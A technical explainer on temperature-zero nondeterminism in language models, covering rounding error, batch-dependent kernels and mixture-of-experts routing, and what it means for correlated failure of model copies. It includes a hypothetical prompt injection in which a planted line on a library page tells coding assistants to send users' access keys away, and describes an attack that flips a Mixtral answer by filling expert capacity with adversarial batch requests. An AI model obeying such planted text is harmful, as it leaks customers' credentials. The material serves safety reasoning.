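# Why language models vary at temperature zero, and whether this makes copies of a model fail independently

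## Greedy decoding, copies of one model, and correlated failure

Large language models often return different texts when users send the same prompt many times at temperature zero. A model writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text, and temperature is a setting, usually offered by providers, that controls how much chance enters each prediction. At temperature zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring piece, so the same prompt should produce identical text. Engineers have traced the differences to rounding errors that change with the load on the server.

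For most purposes this variation is a reproducibility problem, but it also bears on safety. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same weights (the numbers learned in training). If the copies respond identically to identical inputs, an input that makes one copy do something harmful will make every copy that receives it do the same. Variation between copies might make such failures less widespread, and rounding error causes some variation without anyone having to design it.

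### From scores to tokens

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At every step, the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, based on its context, which is the prompt plus everything it has written so far.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, work through a case small enough to follow by hand. A customer-support agent has the context "refund order please" and a vocabulary of only four tokens, each of which stands for an action. The model condenses the context into a vector $h$. For each candidate token $i$ it multiplies $h$ with a learned vector $w_i$ and adds a learned constant $b_i$:

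$$z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i$$

With the tutorial's numbers, the logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and temperature $T$ enters here, as a divisor:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

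The same four logits give very different probabilities as $T$ changes:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

At a temperature of 0.1 the first token's share is already about 0.99999. To see why it must go to 1, divide the probability of any token by that of the top-scoring one. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

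$$\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} = \exp\left(-\frac{z_{\max}-z_i}{T}\right)$$

As $T$ shrinks, the fraction in the exponent grows without limit for every token that scores below the maximum, so the ratio falls to zero and all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring token. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of zero skips it and normally takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. If tokens tie exactly for the highest logit, the limit would split the probability evenly between them, but software typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary, so greedy decoding is still deterministic.

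The program can instead sample deliberately, drawing each token at random according to its probability. At temperature 1, the support agent would escalate about one time in five and deny the request about one time in fifty. Two copies drawing independently would agree on their first token slightly less than half the time (the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.47), whereas under greedy decoding they would always agree.

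Greedy decoding also ignores most of the information in the scores, because it uses only which option scores highest. In the example, the top-two gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, is 1.15. If a disturbance added 0.5 to the score for escalating, a sampling program would escalate more often, but a greedy one would still look up the order. Only a disturbance larger than the gap would change the greedy choice.

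### Why copies should agree

After the program picks a token, it appends the token to the context and the model scores the vocabulary again. The argument for identical output is therefore a simple induction. Two copies with the same weights and prompt compute the same logits, so greedy decoding picks the same first token for both. Their contexts are then identical, so the second token matches too, and so on to the end of the text.

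The argument holds only if the arithmetic is the same each time, as Hydari and Iqbal specify. With the tokens, weights, input shapes and numerical conditions all fixed, a pass through the model is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and similar operations. Training deliberately adds randomness (dropout, a common technique, zeroes some internal values at random), but engineers normally switch this off when the model is in use. Hydari and Iqbal therefore consider it imprecise to call these models inherently random. Even sampling is repeatable if the operator fixes the random number generator's seed along with everything else.

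Suppose 1,000 copies of a coding assistant each work for a different customer. An attacker plants a line on the installation page of a popular software library, telling AI tools to send the customer's access keys to an outside address. Every copy reads the page during the same routine task. If greedy decoding leads one copy to obey the planted line, all 1,000 will obey it, and the attacker will get every customer's keys.

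Suppose the assistant obeys one such page in a hundred. If the 1,000 assistants failed independently, roughly ten of them would leak keys on any given page, and the chance of all 1,000 doing so would be $0.01^{1000}$, or $10^{-2000}$. With identical copies, 99 pages out of 100 cause no leaks, and the remaining page makes all 1,000 assistants leak their keys. The average is ten leaks per page in both cases, but a company can usually recover from ten leaks, notice them and fix the fault before the next page, while it may not survive a thousand in one afternoon. Running a second copy on the same input as a check would not help, because it would make the same mistake.

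In real use, copies of a model often receive different inputs. One customer's project contains different files from another's, and the text that reaches the model may include search results, stored notes or the time of day. These differences can make the copies behave differently even without any differences in rounding. But a trigger strong enough to work in almost any context can still make them fail together. Holding the input fixed isolates the effect of the arithmetic.

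### What users see instead

In practice, the same prompt can produce different outputs at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

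The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs. The runs diverged at the 103rd token, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The prompt and weights were the same in every run. Thinking Machines Lab attributed the variation to the number of requests the server was processing together, which changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding.

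Eighty distinct texts from one prompt do not show that a thousand copies would be less likely to fail together, because the texts may differ only in wording. Where the runs first diverged, some gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and others as New York City, and both are correct. To tell whether variation reduces joint failures, it helps to separate three kinds of change.

A change of wording does not affect the content. For example, one copy of the coding assistant writes "I'll send the keys now" and another writes "Sending the keys", and both send them. A change of meaning alters what the text asserts, as when one copy recommends version 2 of the library and another recommends version 3. A change of action or decision occurs when one copy sends the keys and another refuses or asks its user first.

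For the coding assistant, only the last kind of change prevents a loss. When the text itself is harmful, as with a wrong drug dose or working instructions for a weapon, a change of meaning may be enough, but a change of wording alone never is. All 80 texts could in principle be part of a single joint failure, and of two texts that differ in one token, one could be a refusal and the other not.

Hydari and Iqbal make a similar distinction for agents, between variation in the model's output, the agent's actions and the business outcome. In their description, the surrounding software parses the model's text into an action, runs the action and feeds the result back into the next context. Parsing can remove differences, because many phrasings lead to the same tool call, but it can also magnify them. In the refund example, a single token determines whether the agent looks up an order or denies the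 customer's request, and every later step depends on that choice.

The variation was known before 2025. A reply in *A question on determinism*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives most of the explanation. Floating-point calculations on GPUs introduce tiny differences in the log-probabilities, so when the top two tokens are nearly level, a different one is sometimes chosen. The reply treats the differences as inherent in the chips and does not mention server load. By the time of its Gemini 1.5 models, in 2024, Google was telling customers in Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* that temperature zero always selects the most probable token, but that responses are only "mostly deterministic" and a small amount of variation is still possible.

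### Temperature on the newest models

Many developers can no longer request greedy decoding because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each restricted or withdrawn the temperature setting on recent models.

At OpenAI, the restriction depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot set temperature on either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which implies that developers can still set temperature on these models if they turn reasoning off. OpenAI does not say there whether outputs will be identical. The policy goes back at least to GPT-5. In a forum thread titled *GPT-5 models*, a user who had set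 the temperature to 0.2 posted the resulting error, which stated that the model accepted only the default value of 1.

According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, setting any temperature other than the default returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also tells developers who used temperature zero for determinism that "it never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

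Google moved away from custom temperatures in stages. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving temperature at the default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google then deprecated the setting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These models ignore it, and future generations will return an error if it is set. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* confirms that custom values have no effect. Of the three approaches, this is the easiest to miss, because a program that sends a temperature of zero to Gemini 3.6 Flash gets an ordinary response with no sign that its request for greedy decoding was ignored.

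Google also advises developers who want more determinism to write a system instruction (standing directions placed before the user's message) with explicit rules for their use case. "Determinism" has a looser meaning here than in the induction above. Explicit rules can make acceptable answers much more probable and behaviour more consistent, but they don't change the method of choosing tokens. A good system instruction may therefore keep the decision the same while the wording still varies.

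Much deployed use of language models therefore samples deliberately, and greedy decoding is a special case. Still, anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machines can choose greedy decoding, and some providers encourage it for particular work. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* gives a default of 1.0 but recommends 0.0 for coding and mathematics. Rounding error is also easiest to study under greedy decoding, because without deliberate randomness, any difference between two copies that receive the same input must come from the computation itself. The same errors occur under deliberate sampling, but the random draws mostly hide them.

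Deliberate sampling doesn't prevent joint failure either, because the copies' choices vary only as much as the model's own probabilities allow. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the course of action that leaks the keys, about 990 of the 1,000 coding assistants will take it, even though each one samples independently.

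## How rounding and batch size change the computed scores

In a real model, each logit is a sum of thousands of terms, many of which depend on long sums in earlier layers. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total, which it couldn't do in exact arithmetic.

### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation. Each number has a fixed number of significant digits, called the mantissa, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a decimal format that keeps three digits. The format can hold 3450 exactly, as $3.45 \times 10^3$, and 0.486 as $4.86 \times 10^{-1}$. But 1230 plus 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250 and drops the remaining 3.4.

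The size of the error depends on the order of the additions. Suppose $a = 1230$, $b = 4$ and $c = 4$, and the computer rounds every result to the nearest three-digit number:

$$(a+b)+c:\quad 1230+4=1234\to 1230,\quad\text{then}\quad 1230+4=1234\to 1230$$

$$a+(b+c):\quad 4+4=8,\quad\text{then}\quad 1230+8=1238\to 1240$$

The exact total of 1230 + 4 + 4 is 1238. In this format the next number after 1230 is 1240, so 1234 rounds back to 1230, and adding the fours one at a time leaves the total at 1230. Adding the fours together first gives 8, and 1238 rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$.

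Adding more numbers makes more totals possible. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, $10^{-10}$ and their negatives) and added them in 10,000 random orders. This produced 102 different totals, all within about $10^{-16}$ of zero.

Real machines use binary digits, or bits. Three formats matter most for language models:

| Format | Total bits | Mantissa bits | Approximate decimal digits | Gap between 1 and the next number |
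|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 16 | 7 | 2.4 | 0.0078 |
| float16 | 16 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.00098 |
| float32 | 32 | 23 | 7.2 | 0.00000012 |

Models commonly run in bfloat16, which is coarser than the three-digit decimal format. The gaps between the numbers it can represent widen as the numbers grow, and near 100 it can represent only multiples of 0.5.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a sum, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first and then the 1 gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In float32, both orders give the same bits. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, however, the order changes the last bits in both formats.

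Most software is designed to limit these differences. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning framework PyTorch, kernels that multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers typically keep their running totals in float32 and round to 16 bits when they store the result. Two orders of addition may then give float32 totals that differ only in the last few bits, and the final rounding usually removes the difference. But if the two totals lie on either side of a rounding boundary, the stored results differ by a full step in the 16-bit format. Some GPUs, especially newer ones, also round a few of the intermediate totals to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch's default settings allow this for bfloat16.

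### The thread-order hypothesis

A program that always added its numbers in the same order would make the same rounding errors every time. For rounding to make the same prompt give different results on different runs, something must change the order.

Many explanations attribute the variation to parallel processing. Language models usually run on GPUs, chips whose many cores calculate at the same time. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. A reduction is an operation that combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them. Suppose a kernel has to add 100 numbers and gives one to each of 100 cores. Each core could add its number to a shared total with an atomic addition, an instruction that guarantees every number is counted but doesn't fix the order. The order then depends on which cores finish first.

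Finishing times vary from run to run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists several reasons, including groups of threads (the parallel strands of a program) still waiting for data from memory, differences in what the caches contain, and changes in clock speed, for instance when the chip gets hot. If the order of the additions depended on finishing times, two runs on the same data could round differently. Yuan and colleagues explain the variation this way, describing the order as a permutation that thread scheduling determines.

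Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab quoted that account in September 2025 and rejected it as the explanation for why language models vary at temperature zero. Their main evidence is a test in which they multiplied two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices of random bfloat16 numbers on a GPU, then repeated the multiplication 1,000 times. Every repetition matched the first result bit for bit. The GPU was using floating-point numbers and many cores at once, so if the cores' finishing times affected the rounding, at least some of the four million entries should have changed.

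The results did not change because the kernel does not need atomic additions. Thinking Machines Lab reports that a model's forward pass, the computation that turns a context into logits, usually contains none. Kernel writers can avoid them with little loss of speed. Often there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy. If the kernel has to sum the entries of each of 500 vectors, for example, each core can take a whole vector and add its entries from start to finish. If there are too few sums, the kernel can split each one into fixed parts. For a sum of 100 numbers, five cores can add 20 each, and a final step can add the five partial totals in a set order. The order in which the cores finish does not affect the result, because the final step waits for all of them.

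NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in these studies, offers the same choice in its software. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* explains that the library's reduction routine by default combines numbers in a fixed tree, first within each thread, then across groups of threads, and finally across the whole chip. The total is always the same for the same input, settings and GPU. Programmers who want more speed can allow atomic additions instead, but repeated sums of the same array then give slightly different totals. In the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user quotes documentation in which NVIDIA guarantees that cuBLAS, its library of matrix routines, produces identical bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. The guarantee does not hold across versions of the library.

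Cankaya tested whole models rather than single multiplications. The tests used two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without any settings that force determinism. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. When Cankaya held the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs fixed, repeated runs gave bit-identical results for almost every model. The few exceptions involved atomic additions. Results also matched between two cards of the same type rented from different companies.

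### How server load changes the order

If timing within the chip does not change the order, something else that varies between runs must. Thinking Machines Lab says it is the server's load.

A GPU works most efficiently on many requests at once, so servers pass requests through the model in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how modern servers update the batch after each pass, when finished requests leave and new ones can join. The batch size therefore rises and falls with traffic.

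Kernels adapt to these changes to keep the cores busy. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two cores and rows of four numbers, where the kernel has to add up each row. If the batch contains only one row, giving it all to one core would leave the other idle. The kernel therefore splits the row and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four rows there is enough work for both cores, so each core takes complete rows and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. In the three-digit decimal format, the row 1230, 4, 4, 4 then has a total of 1240 when it is alone and 1230 when three other rows accompany it. (The exact total is 1242.)

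Neither total is random. The row gives 1240 every time it is alone and 1230 every time the batch has four rows. The kernel therefore has run-to-run determinism, which means that exactly the same computation, including the same batch, always gives identical results. What it lacks is batch invariance, which would give a request identical results whatever else is in its batch. Zhao and colleagues define this formally. Let $F_n(X)_i$ be the result that kernel $F$ computes for request $i$ in a batch $X$ of $n$ requests. The kernel is batch-invariant if

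$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j \quad \text{for all } n, m, i, j$$

In words, if the same request appears in two batches, its results must match, whatever the sizes of the batches and wherever it stands in them. Many kernels satisfy a weaker condition, position invariance. For any reordering $P$ of the requests in a batch,

$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

so a request can move to another place in the batch without any change in its result, as long as the batch keeps its size.

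The same server can thus be deterministic for its operator but unpredictable for its users. An operator who recorded every request and replayed them in the same batches would get the same outputs. A user controls only one request and normally can't see or choose the others, which determine the batch size and therefore the order of the additions. If two copies of the coding assistant read the same planted line, one on a server with three other requests and the other on a server with 40, they may compute slightly different logits for the next token.

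Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates the effect with two matrices, one of 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns and the other of 4,096 by 4,096, both filled with evenly spaced numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. The program first multiplies only the top row of the first matrix by the second matrix. It then multiplies the whole first matrix by the second and takes the top row of the result. Mathematically, the two results are identical, because the other 2,047 rows of the first matrix don't affect the top row of the product. On the GPU, they differed by as much as 1,669.25, and this maximum was the same every time the program ran.

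The difference is so large because of the inputs. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, some close to a million in size, and the positive and negative products largely cancel. Before they cancel, the running total can reach about a billion, where neighbouring float32 numbers are 64 apart. The numbers inside a language model are far smaller, so the test shows that batch size changes the result, but not how much it changes a model's logits.

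PyTorch's documentation also warns that the first element of a batched matrix product is not guaranteed to match, bit for bit, the same product computed alone. PyTorch could compute each element of the batch separately, but this would be slower.

The other requests affect the result only through their number and length, and no information passes from one user's text to another's. Cankaya kept one request fixed and varied the requests around it, and the words in those requests did not change the fixed request's results in any experiment.

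### RMSNorm

Many operations in a language model handle each number separately, for example by multiplying it by a constant. These operations involve no sums, so Thinking Machines Lab treats them as batch-invariant. The operations that do involve sums are RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

The batch affects all of these differently in the two phases of a request. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, so a single pass can involve thousands of tokens. In the second, decoding, it produces one new token per pass for each request, so a pass involves only as many tokens as there are requests in the batch.

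RMSNorm rescales the vector that represents a token so that its entries keep a standard size. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and learned weights $g$, it computes

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

The simplest efficient kernel computes the reduction, a sum of squares, by giving each token's vector to one core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more vectors than cores, each core handles several in turn, and the order of additions within each sum stays the same. Increasing the batch from 200 vectors to 2,000 therefore doesn't change the rounding.

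The order of addition changes when there are too few vectors to occupy all the cores. The kernel may then split each sum into parts to use the idle cores, and combine the partial totals at the end. This is most likely during decoding, when each request contributes a single vector. An H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, has 132 cores, so without a split, a batch of 30 requests would leave about 100 idle. Every entry of $y$ has the same divisor, so a change in how the sum is rounded can shift the whole vector.

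### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes more computing time than any other operation in the model. Each entry of the result is a separate sum of $K$ products, where $K$ is the length of the vectors. A typical kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each to one core, which computes the complete sum for every entry in the tile.

A small result may not have enough tiles to occupy every core. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a result of 1,024 by 1,024 entries divided into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, enough for fewer than half the cores of an H100. The kernel can then use split-K, in which several cores each add up part of the $K$ products and a further step combines their totals. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the shape of the matrices determines whether a kernel uses split-K and how many parts it creates. One dimension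 is the number of tokens in the pass, so a request that joins or leaves can change how every other request's sums are grouped.

The order of addition can change even without split-K. Modern GPUs contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. According to Cankaya, a bfloat16 instruction on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, adds eight products to the running total, then eight more. The hardware fixes the order within an instruction, but the software selects which instruction to use. An instruction built for a tile of length 256 would waste seven eighths of its work on a batch of 32, so the software may switch to a smaller instruction, which can add the products in a different order. For a batch of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

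It is hard to predict when cuBLAS will switch kernels. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernel it chose for different matrix shapes and had to catalogue the choices. PyTorch has a setting that turns off split-K for 16-bit multiplications, but this alone would not stop cuBLAS from changing the tile or the instruction.

Another method, stream-K, divides the work more evenly by splitting the sums differently for different tiles. This also breaks position invariance, so moving a request within a batch can change its result even if the batch size stays the same.

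### Attention

Attention lets a model use earlier tokens to interpret the current one. The model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values according to those weights. The kernel therefore adds along the length of the text as well as along the vectors. The server caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

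During decoding, each request has only one new query, which leaves little work to divide between the cores. Many kernels therefore use split-KV, which divides the cached keys and values into sections, processes them on different cores, and combines the results. With 1,000 cached tokens and four splits, each core handles 250 tokens. If a change in the batch reduces the number of splits to two, each core handles 500, and the partial totals cover different groups of tokens than before.

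Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, reproduce code in which this dependence is explicit. They found it while studying GPU kernels that AI agents had written. For requests with long contexts, the code calculates the number of splits as

$$\text{splits} = \min\left(64,\ \left\lceil \frac{528}{8 \times \text{batch size}} \right\rceil\right)$$

The brackets around the fraction mean rounding up. A request alone in its batch gets 64 splits. In a batch of eight it gets nine, in a batch of 32 three, and in a batch of 66 or more one. The number 528 is four times the H100's 132 cores, so the formula probably aims to give each core about four pieces of work. If the requests in the batch have shorter contexts on average, the code uses 264 instead of 528. The lengths of other users' conversations can therefore change the order of the additions even if the number of requests stays the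 same.

The scores can also depend on how the server processes a request's own text. Servers often cut a long prompt into chunks and process each chunk together with other users' decoding steps, a method called chunked prefill. They may also store the keys and values of a common opening, such as a system instruction, and reuse them for later requests. When the model processes the 1,000th token of a prompt, the cache may therefore hold all 999 earlier tokens, some of them, or none. Attention is batch-invariant only if it adds numbers in the same order in every case.

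Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of how caching can change the way a kernel groups its additions. Suppose the kernel works through the keys in blocks of 32 and handles cached and new keys separately. A 128-token prompt processed all at once fills four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are already in the cache and 48 are new, the cached ones take up three blocks (32, 32 and 16) and the new ones two (32 and 16). The kernel then adds up five groups instead of four, although the text is identical.

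### Sums across several GPUs

Large models often don't fit on one GPU, so operators divide them between several. The GPUs then have to add up their partial results, in a step called all-reduce. Thinking Machines Lab leaves this step out of its analysis, but Zhao and colleagues include it in their survey of the kernels in their own system:

| Operation | Same result at any batch size | Same result at any position in a batch of fixed size |
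|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | No | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
| Attention with split-KV | No | No |
| Attention without split-KV | Yes | Yes |
| All-reduce around a ring of GPUs | No | No |
| All-reduce along a fixed tree | Yes | Yes |

A ring can add different parts of the data in different orders, so a request's result may depend on where its numbers are stored. A fixed tree avoids this. The "yes" for attention without split-KV covers only changes to the other requests in the batch. The order of additions may still change if the server cuts the prompt into different chunks.

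Gond and colleagues describe how these small differences spread. Each layer takes the slightly altered output of the previous layer and adds its own rounding differences. A final matrix multiplication computes the logits, so a change in batch size can shift the score of every token, even if it altered only a few sums in the early layers. Engineers have written batch-invariant kernels that keep the order of additions fixed, but they run somewhat slower.

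### Exceptions and other chips

Cankaya found atomic additions in certain kernels for quantized models. Engineers compress these models' weights into small integers to save memory, and the kernels convert them back. Bao and colleagues are therefore right to call atomic additions uncommon in a forward pass, whereas Gond and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab say that its kernels don't use them. Qwen 3 8B gave identical results on every run with two of the kernels Cankaya tried. With a third, exllama, the probabilities differed between runs of the same input, and Cankaya found atomic additions in its source code. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a much larger model with 4-bit weights, also varied from run to run, and Cankaya traced this to the same kind of conversion from integers.

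The thread-order hypothesis is correct for these kernels. Two copies can round differently even with the same input, batch size and type of chip. Atomic additions are more common in training, in the backward pass that computes how to adjust the weights. A deployed copy does not run a backward pass, so the atomic additions in that pass do not affect how it answers a given prompt.

Changing the batch size also does not always change the order of operations. In Cankaya's tests, changing the number of requests during prefill no longer changed the results once the prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, probably because the software used one kernel for all large inputs. During decoding, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results. Of the 83 AI-written kernels that Bao and colleagues could test for batch invariance, 19 failed. Such kernels can still pass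 ordinary correctness tests, which accept small deviations from a reference result.

Thinking Machines Lab states that servers using CPUs or TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) have the same problem. A short program by karpathy, *pytorch strangeness* (2023), provides direct evidence for CPUs. It passes a row of 768 numbers through one layer of a neural network, first alone and then with a second row. The two results for the first row differ by about 0.00002. The program does not select a GPU, so PyTorch would run it on the CPU. A plain matrix multiplication with the same weights showed no difference, which suggests that the layer used a different routine for one row than for two.

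Results on a CPU can also vary when the batch stays the same. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* says that its matrix routines may give slightly different results from run to run on the same inputs, because the order of internal operations can change. Intel offers a mode that prevents this under certain conditions. One condition, listed in Intel's *Reproducibility Conditions*, is that the number of threads stays constant, since the software may otherwise adjust it while running. Even operations applied to each number separately can give inconsistent results on a CPU. Thinking Machines Lab notes that some kernels process most of an array with instructions that handle several numbers at once and the remainder with ordinary instructions, and the two kinds may round differently.

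Thinking Machines Lab provides no measurements for TPUs, and Cankaya tested only NVIDIA GPUs. The claim that TPU servers have the same problem follows from the mechanism, which requires only limited precision, batches that vary with traffic, and kernels that change the order of additions with batch size. A TPU or GPU server whose kernels kept the order fixed would not have the problem.

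## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

Batch size can change the rounding in any language model. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This routing can turn a small change into a large one. Other users' requests can affect the choice of experts in two ways. If each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, tokens from other requests may fill an expert's capacity. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order.

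### How a layer uses its experts

A typical layer of a language model consists of attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model has several such networks, called experts, in each layer and uses only some of them for each token, so it can have many parameters and still need fairly little computation to run. Mixtral-8×7B, an open-weight model, has eight experts per layer and sends each token to two of them. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) reports that Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token.

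Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, set out the calculation for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$, which gives one score $s_i$ per expert. It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores (call this set $S$) and ignores the others. A softmax over the remaining scores gives each chosen expert a weight $g_i$, and the layer's output $y$ is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

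$$s = xW_r, \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in S}\exp(s_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, with scores of 2.000, 1.000 and 0.999, and $K$ is 2. The router keeps A and B, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If A's output is 1 and B's is 2 (real outputs are long vectors), the layer produces $0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times 2 = 1.27$. C contributes nothing, although its score is only 0.001 below B's.

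### Competition for places

Nothing in this calculation stops most of a batch from choosing the same expert, which would overload that expert and leave others idle. Designers therefore often set a capacity, a maximum number of tokens that each expert will process per batch. Hayes and colleagues give the usual formula. For a batch of $N$ tokens and $n$ experts, with $k$ experts per token,

$$\text{capacity} = \text{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,N}{n}\right)$$

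where $C$ is a slack factor. If $C$ is 1, the experts together have just enough places for every token, provided that the tokens spread evenly. A larger $C$ leaves room for some imbalance.

Their example has two experts and two requests of two tokens each. If each token goes to one expert and $C$ is 1, each expert has capacity for $1 \times 1 \times 4 / 2 = 2$ tokens. Suppose all four tokens score highest for expert 1. A common method assigns tokens in batch order, so the first request's two tokens fill expert 1, leaving no room for the second request's tokens. Some systems then drop those tokens, so they skip the experts and pass to the next layer unchanged. Others reroute them to an expert with spare capacity.

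For example, suppose one of the second request's tokens enters the layer with a value of 3.0, to which expert 1 would add 0.5 and from which expert 2 would subtract 0.2. The token leaves with a value of 3.5 if expert 1 has room, 3.0 if the system drops it, and 2.8 if the system reroutes it to expert 2. If the router had favored expert 2 for the first request's tokens, expert 1 would have had room for this token, and it would have left with a value of 3.5.

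These differences would remain even if the arithmetic were exact. The content of other requests matters too, because it determines which experts fill up. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, describe tokens from different inputs as competing for places, and conclude that such a model is deterministic only for a whole batch, not for a single sequence.

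Hayes and colleagues showed that an attacker could change a model's answer to one prompt by controlling the other requests in its batch. They gave Mixtral the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" in a batch with seven requests that the attacker controlled. Each of the eight requests had 12 tokens, and each expert could process at most 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. At first the most probable next token was "2", at 25.9%, followed by "1" at about 20%. The attacker changed words in the other seven requests at random and kept the changes that helped. After 60 rounds, those requests had filled one expert completely, which displaced a token of the target prompt, and "1" became the most probable answer.

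The demonstration depended on favourable conditions. Mixtral's standard code has no capacity limit, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one, and the attack failed once each expert could take half the tokens in the batch. The target prompt also had to come last, because the attack did not change the answer when it came first.

### The GPT-4 hypothesis

In August 2023 a blogger writing as 152334H proposed that this kind of routing explained why GPT-4 varied at temperature zero. According to a summary of the post, Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), the blogger attributed the variation to batched inference in a mixture-of-experts model rather than to a bug or floating-point inaccuracy. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design, so the argument assumed that GPT-4 was such a model. The evidence was that GPT-4, and possibly some GPT-3.5 models, varied substantially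 more than OpenAI's other models. The blogger speculated that GPT-3.5-turbo might therefore also be a mixture of experts.

The main rival explanation was the thread-order hypothesis, which Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, says he had believed "like many others". Thinking Machines Lab's work on batch invariance does not fully support either explanation. The 2023 post was right to look for the cause in the batch, but it dismissed rounding error, which changes with batch size. Rounding error changes this way in dense models too, so variation at temperature zero is not evidence of a capacity limit.

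The model in the lab's Feynman test, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, is a mixture of experts ("A22B" means that 22 billion parameters are active for each token). *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that the lab removed the differences between runs by using kernels that fix the order of additions. Such kernels would not stop a full expert from dropping tokens, so dropped tokens probably did not cause the variation in that test.

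None of this shows why GPT-4 varies more. One would expect greater variation from a mixture of experts with limited places, but also from one without a limit in which rounding errors change the router's choice of experts. The blogger's comparison between models cannot distinguish these two explanations.

### Whether servers still drop tokens

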